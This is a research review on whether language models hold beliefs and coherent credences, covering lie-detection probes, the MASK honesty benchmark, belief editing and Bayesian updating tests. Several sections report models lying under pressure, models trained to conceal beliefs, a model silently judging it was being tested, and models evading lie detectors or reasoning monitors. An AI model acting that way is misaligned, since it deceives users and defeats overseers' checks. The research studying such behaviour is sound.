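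To detect a lie, a measure must use evidence other than the suspect answer, either the model's answers in other circumstances or its internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for an internal pattern to represent truth: it carries information about what is true, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. They show why carrying information is not enough with the example of a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them, since he buys shares on his own bad tips. Similarly, a probe trained on a model's internal activity could extract accurate answers that the model never uses.

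### Early probes

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They trained the first kind on statements labelled true or false about subjects such as animals and chemical elements, and tested it on a subject they had left out. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. In the negation test mentioned earlier, probes that had seen no negated sentences in training were right about only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Their output probably depended mostly on the rest of the sentence and very little on the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

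The second kind of probe, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no labels. Researchers train it to give a sentence and its negation numbers that add up to about 1, without giving both 0.5. In effect, they use probabilistic coherence to search for beliefs. On simple sentences the method did little better than guessing, with accuracy between 50% and 57%, and the probes often learned only to detect which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

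Even an accurate probe of this kind would not measure credences. The penalty that keeps it away from 0.5 is the square of the smaller number, so a probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 incurs 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however confident the model itself is. Training also pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, so the result can't be used to tell whether the model is coherent. These failures concern two methods on one old model and don't rule out better probes.

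### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Many earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy, so a more accurate model could seem more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by recording the truth about each claim, the model's answer under pressure, and its answer when it has no reason to mislead anyone. A model is inaccurate if its unpressured answer is false, and it lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its unpressured one.

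People wrote the prompts for its 1,500 examples, which put a model in situations where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and do not count its statement as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of the six kinds of example, the prompt itself supplies the facts in private, so there are no separate questions about belief.

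Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, all since replaced by newer models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The method may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models passed the consistency checks more often and so had more recorded beliefs to contradict.

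An automated judge decided what each answer claimed, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

MASK can therefore detect some lies without looking inside the model. But it still relies on revealed belief, which researchers infer from answers they have reason to trust. A model that told the same lie in every setting would count as honest but mistaken. Research on internal probes often relies on revealed belief too. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels a reply as a lie when a model instructed to deceive gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

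### Testing lie detectors on models trained to lie

To check a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, but finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) partly avoid this circularity by training models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that their answers deny. One model hides its belief that its user is a woman. When she asks for a French translation of a sentence about herself, the model uses feminine forms, but when she asks whether it knows her gender, it says that it has no information. The translation is good evidence of the belief because the model relied on her gender to choose the feminine forms.

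They tried four detectors on 13 such models. One is closely related to MAC. After a suspect answer, the model gets 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the detector records the log odds of "yes" against "no" for each, which is the Yes-No approximation on a different scale. A classifier then learns which patterns of answers accompany lies. Two other detectors probe the model's internal activity, and the fourth is another language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning.

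The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50. The figures for the first three detectors are medians.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

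The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The score is partly due to how Cooney and colleagues had verified the models' beliefs: they inspected the same kind of reasoning and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They conclude that no current detector can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence, though detectors may still help as one tool among several. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that training can teach a model to evade its method of reading knowledge that a model withholds, and makes a similar recommendation for that method.

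### Translating internal activity into text

Detectors that read a model's reasoning work only if the model writes down what matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. This is also one reason the company's interpretability team, which used to aim for a full account of how models work, now concentrates on tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

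One such tool translates internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a piece of the original model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. MAC could miss such a belief, since a model that doesn't mention it might also deny it when asked.

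The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activity, but not that the model uses that information as the description suggests. Even when a description such as "this looks like a test" reveals a belief that the model conceals, it does not measure how strong that belief is, because it includes no number.

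## Changing a model's beliefs, and how coherent models are in tests

Someone whose credences cohere today still has to change them when evidence arrives. The standard rule for doing so is Bayesian updating. After learning some evidence e, a person's new credence in a hypothesis h should be

cr_new(h) = cr(e | h) × cr(h) / cr(e)

where cr(e | h) is how strongly she expected e if h is true. Take the man who thinks a shop is open and then sees its shutters down. Suppose his credence that it was open was 0.9, and that he expects lowered shutters 5% of the time when the shop is open and 90% of the time when it is closed. His credence in seeing them down was 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.135, so his new credence that the shop is open should be 0.045 / 0.135, or one third.

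Hofweber and colleagues argue that this norm does not yet bind language models, because it is unclear what a model's evidence would be. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others in conversation, and the authors think present models do neither in the relevant sense. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, but such changes come from outside, much as a blow to the head might change a person's beliefs. If the model aims at truth, its beliefs must still cohere after the change.

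### Whether models have evidence

This claim is harder to defend for models that read documents, search the web and run programs. A user who tells a chatbot that the airline has cancelled her flight is informing it. A sensor reading that reaches a model through a tool connects it to the world about as directly as a camera would, and Hofweber and colleagues accept a camera as a possible route to belief. Their Minimal Assent Connection (MAC) also applies to such cases, because researchers can place a document before the question and see how the probability of "yes" changes.

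Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a document changes only the prompt, not the weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. But a person with amnesia should still respond to what she sees now. A better reply uses their own distinction between models that only predict text and models tuned for truth. For a model that only predicts text, "the shutters were down" helps predict the next words, and in a ghost story the shop may well be open anyway. The sentence is evidence about a shop only for a model whose states are supposed to represent shops accurately. But this reply implies that the norm applies to truth-tuned models that read documents, which is more than Hofweber and colleagues grant.

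Tests of how well models would meet it have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models evidence that varied in reliability and relevance. The models' confidence rose as it should with true evidence, but they broke other Bayesian assumptions with other kinds of evidence. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed coin flips one at a time to seven fine-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and recorded the probability each gave to heads on the next flip. For someone who starts with no view about the coin's bias, the right value is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), so eight heads in ten flips should give 0.75. Smaller models often gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

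Those models answered without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also tested models that could reason at length and run code. One task was to classify invented proteins from experimental results. The researchers generated the proteins and their probabilities afresh, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' theorem. Modern reasoning models computed the exact credences when a formula existed, and used code to approximate them closely when none did.

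So Hofweber and colleagues cannot exempt models by arguing that models are unable to update. Still, a model that writes out Bayes' theorem may just be doing arithmetic, and the number it reaches need not affect anything else it does. Exact updating doesn't guarantee good results either. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues found that a learned rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact updating, which indicates that the models' own assumptions about probabilities were wrong.

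Training on true answers seems to teach models only partly how to update their beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma-2 9B. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user, inferring her preferences from her earlier choices. One copy had learned from the flights users actually chose, and the other from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. The copy trained on true answers matched the Bayesian assistant 69% of the time, and the other copy 84%. The original model scored close to the one-third expected from guessing.

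A likely reason is that the true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet know. Rewarding that choice can mean rewarding a lucky guess, whereas the Bayesian assistant's answer reflects the evidence available at the time.

### Faithful learning or failed rationality

Hofweber and colleagues think it is hard to test the rationality of today's models because the norms that apply to them can conflict. Suppose half of a model's training text gives one date for a battle and half gives another. After fine-tuning for truthfulness, the model affirms one date or the other depending on how people phrase the question. This looks irrational because the model ought to be consistent, but it was also supposed to learn its training text, which was inconsistent.

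They propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. Ordinary text is unsuitable, partly because its consistency is so hard to check. Even deciding whether a set of simple logical formulas is consistent is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

The conflict may be less serious than they suggest. A child whose parents teach her contradictory things has an excuse for inconsistent beliefs, but she still ought to sort them out. Likewise, the source of a model's contradiction could explain it without exempting the model from the norm of coherence. Training on consistent text would not fully isolate rationality either, because a model that learned the text badly might still contradict itself, and the same answer would then be a failure of both prediction and coherence.

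### Whose belief an edit changes

A model might also give contradictory answers without anyone holding both beliefs. The companion paper, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), discusses the view that a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text. On this view, the model represents what an astronomer believes when it continues an astronomer's lecture, and the opposite when it continues a flat-earther's pamphlet. The beliefs would belong to the simulated speakers, and the model would have none of its own.

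This makes model editing hard to interpret. An engineer who edits a model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" has not specified whose belief she is changing. The model might give the new answer when a prompt leads it to write as one kind of speaker but not as another.

Fine-tuning may give a model something closer to a single point of view, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how far. When an edit fails to spread to related answers, the editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may still be imitating its training text. They also doubt that editing draws on any ability to revise beliefs. Pre-training uses fixed text and RLHF uses fixed ratings, so neither clearly teaches a model to adjust its other beliefs when one changes. But they note that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources during fine-tuning,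 which is a sign of such an ability.

### The companion experiment

When one of a model's beliefs is edited, it is often unclear how its other beliefs should change. If a model comes to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian? Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response.

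They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They linked ten relations in pairs so that, for example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. For each subject and relation, they generated ten sentences. At least six named the correct object, and the others could name a wrong one. They added sentences labelled true or false, and sentences containing "and", "or" and "not". The corpus covered 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens. They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, and it learned over 90% of the facts.

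For the standard of comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus. Its credence that a subject has a particular object depends on counts:

credence = (1 + n) / (K + N)

Here n is the number of sentences naming that object, N is the number of sentences about that subject and relation, and K is the number of possible objects. If there are five possible schools and seven of ten sentences name Yale, the credence in Yale is 8/15, or 0.53. To calculate the credence in an occupation, the Bayesian model multiplies the credence in each school the person might have attended by the share of that school's students with the occupation, then adds up the results.

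The researchers then generated 5,000 test cases. For each one, they adjusted a small part of the language model's weights until it gave the new answer. They gave the Bayesian model the same claim as evidence, with just enough weight to raise its credence in that claim to at least 0.95.

The corpus described Grace Stone Coates as educated at "scions", and one edit changed this to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, the change should have made her most likely occupation politician instead of Hollywood producer. The edited model gave the new university a high probability but did not update her occupation. It did not even treat the sentence "Grace Stone Coates educated at san salvador university" as true.

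The next table covers the edits that should have changed a related answer in this way. The error is the average distance between the language model's probability and the Bayesian credence.

| Measure | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the related fact | 97% | 1% |
| Error on the edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error on the related fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

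The correct answer had changed in all the cases behind the fall to 1%, so a model that kept its old answers would have shown almost exactly the same fall. The fall therefore does not mean that editing wiped out what the model knew. Across all the edits, accuracy on related facts fell from 93% to 76%, and answers about other subjects hardly changed.

Hase and colleagues also measured logical coherence. In this table, P(A) is the probability that the model labels sentence A true, and the errors are averages across all edits.

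| Test | Requirement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | The probability of stating A equals P(A) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Not | P(A) = 1 − P(not A) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| And | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Or | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The "and" and "or" tests assume that A and B are independent, which the probability axioms do not require. If A and B each have probability 0.6, the correct probability for "A and B" under the "and" test is 0.36, but any value from 0.2 to 0.6 is coherent. The researchers paired sentences at random, so independence may often be roughly right, but some of the measured error could come from this assumption.

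The "not" test has a different problem. The corpus's labels are always correct for sentences containing "not" but noisy for plain sentences. A model that learned both perfectly might label a true sentence true 70% of the time and its negation true almost never. These probabilities add up to about 0.7 instead of 1, so part of the error could come from accurately learning an incoherent corpus, an ambiguity that controlled text was supposed to remove.

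### What the experiment says about the norms

Hofweber and colleagues summarise this work by saying that the model's probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in its training data. They take this as largely favouring the view that rational norms affect models. The published experiment doesn't establish that the probabilities track incoherence. Researchers could test this by training several models on corpora with different amounts of conflict, but Hase and colleagues trained one model on one corpus. The share of wrong sentences ranges from none to four in ten depending on the fact, but they report no comparison between facts with different shares. Before any editing, the model's probabilities already differed from the Bayesian credences by 0.23 on average, even for the facts the researchers were about to edit.

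A perfect match would also be ambiguous. If seven in ten sentences describe Green as an architect, a credence of about 0.7 is both a sensible response to conflicting testimony and what next-token training rewards.

A more basic difficulty is that the model was only pre-trained. Hofweber and colleagues hold that such models are generally arational, because only training aimed at truth makes the norms apply. They make an exception for models trained on text selected to be true, but this corpus deliberately includes false sentences. By their account, then, the model's failures cannot show that it was irrational. The experiment is good evidence about one editing method on a small model that had not learned what "and" and "not" mean. Testing the norms would require repeating the experiment on a model fine-tuned for truthfulness.

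### Pre-trained models and size

If pre-trained models are arational, they might still be coherent. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on models from five families, all with pre-training only and none much larger than 14 billion weights. One set of prompts concerned a speaker's favourite novelist. The researchers measured the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" before and after the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how likely the model was to produce that remark after each author's name. Bayes' theorem connects these quantities:

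new odds = old odds × P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds that Bayes' theorem requires and the changes that occur. Across 6,460 combinations of authors, remarks and similar items, it was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion weights and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

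A high coefficient does not mean the updates are the right size, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. All the models moved too little. If the old odds on Austen were 1 to 2 and her admirers were four times as likely to make the remark, the new odds should be 2 to 1. At the average rate for the larger Llama model, they would reach only about 0.94 to 1.

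These results are compatible with the paper's division, which is about which norms apply to a model, not how coherent its answers are. Coherence may simply help a model predict text. The propositions also fit the simulator view, since "My favourite author is Jane Austen" is about an imagined speaker's tastes. But the results make the division less useful in practice. If larger pre-trained models become more coherent without aiming at truth, an engineer can use that coherence to predict their answers whether or not any norm requires them to be coherent.

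### Revising full beliefs

*Full* beliefs need a different standard, because Bayes' theorem applies only to credences. The best-known one is AGM, a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. *AGM-Bench* applies six of its requirements to language models. With help from the formal definitions in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), they come to roughly this:

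- *Success*: the revised beliefs include the new claim.
- *Consistency*: they contain no contradiction, unless the new claim is itself contradictory.
- *Inclusion*: they contain nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new claim together.
- *Vacuity*: if the new claim does not conflict with the old beliefs, all of those stay.
- *Extensionality*: two logically equivalent claims lead to the same revision.
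- *Preservation*: beliefs unrelated to the new claim stay as they were.

Suppose a model believes that a server is offline and that the office is shut. If it learns that the server is online, it should drop the first belief and keep the second. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually met Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several successive revisions, models kept claims they should have given up and dropped others that the new information did not affect. Two older reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster over a series of revisions.

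Success is a questionable requirement for a chatbot, because one that accepted everything its users told it would meet the requirement and hold many false beliefs. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) describes revision as the case where new information is correct beyond any doubt, and *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this complete deference to new information among the standard criticisms of AGM.

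The chat models in this test had been fine-tuned, so they are closer than Imran and colleagues' models to the kind that Hofweber and colleagues think can be rational. But someone who reads the premises of a logic puzzle need not believe them. Failures in artificial scenarios may therefore show that a model reasons poorly about suppositions, without showing much about how it revises its own beliefs.

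### Beliefs and actions in diagnosis

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities that models state explain what they do. It used four medical tasks, such as detecting structural heart disease, with 200 patients for each. A model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation, then chose in a separate one to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

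If a model's stated probability captures everything it has concluded about a patient, also knowing its action should not help predict whether she is ill. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease mainly in the group where it is more common. Its diagnoses then reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

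Yamin and colleagues also checked whether actions moved in a consistent direction as stated probabilities rose. The actions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one.

The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent with one another. If 40% of patients smoke, and the risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for others, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%. The language models typically broke this rule by much more than did a statistical model used for comparison, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this test.

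These results moderately support the paper's division. Fine-tuned models can have stated probabilities that help to explain their actions, which is what Hofweber and colleagues want from belief. But those probabilities can help to explain actions even when they violate probabilism, so coherence matters less for explaining behaviour than their argument suggests. The tests also cannot rule out a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs.

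### Drift under repeated answering

Answering a question gives nobody new evidence about it. A rational person therefore cannot expect her credence to rise or fall just because she answers the same question again. In symbols,

E[crₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = crₙ

The expected credence after k more answers should equal the present credence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this requirement on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in its context, and calculated its probabilities for the options at each step. In one example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

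Starting the sequence with a few answers the model had given independently reduced the drift. Further fine-tuning that pulled the model's early probabilities towards its later ones also reduced it. This training rewarded agreement with the model's later answers, whether or not they were true, so coherence in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that its states aim at truth.

More coherent probabilities were not always better calibrated. On one set of science questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.125 when it answered directly. After the extra training, the gap rose to 0.194 with one independent answer at the start, but fell to 0.085 with five.
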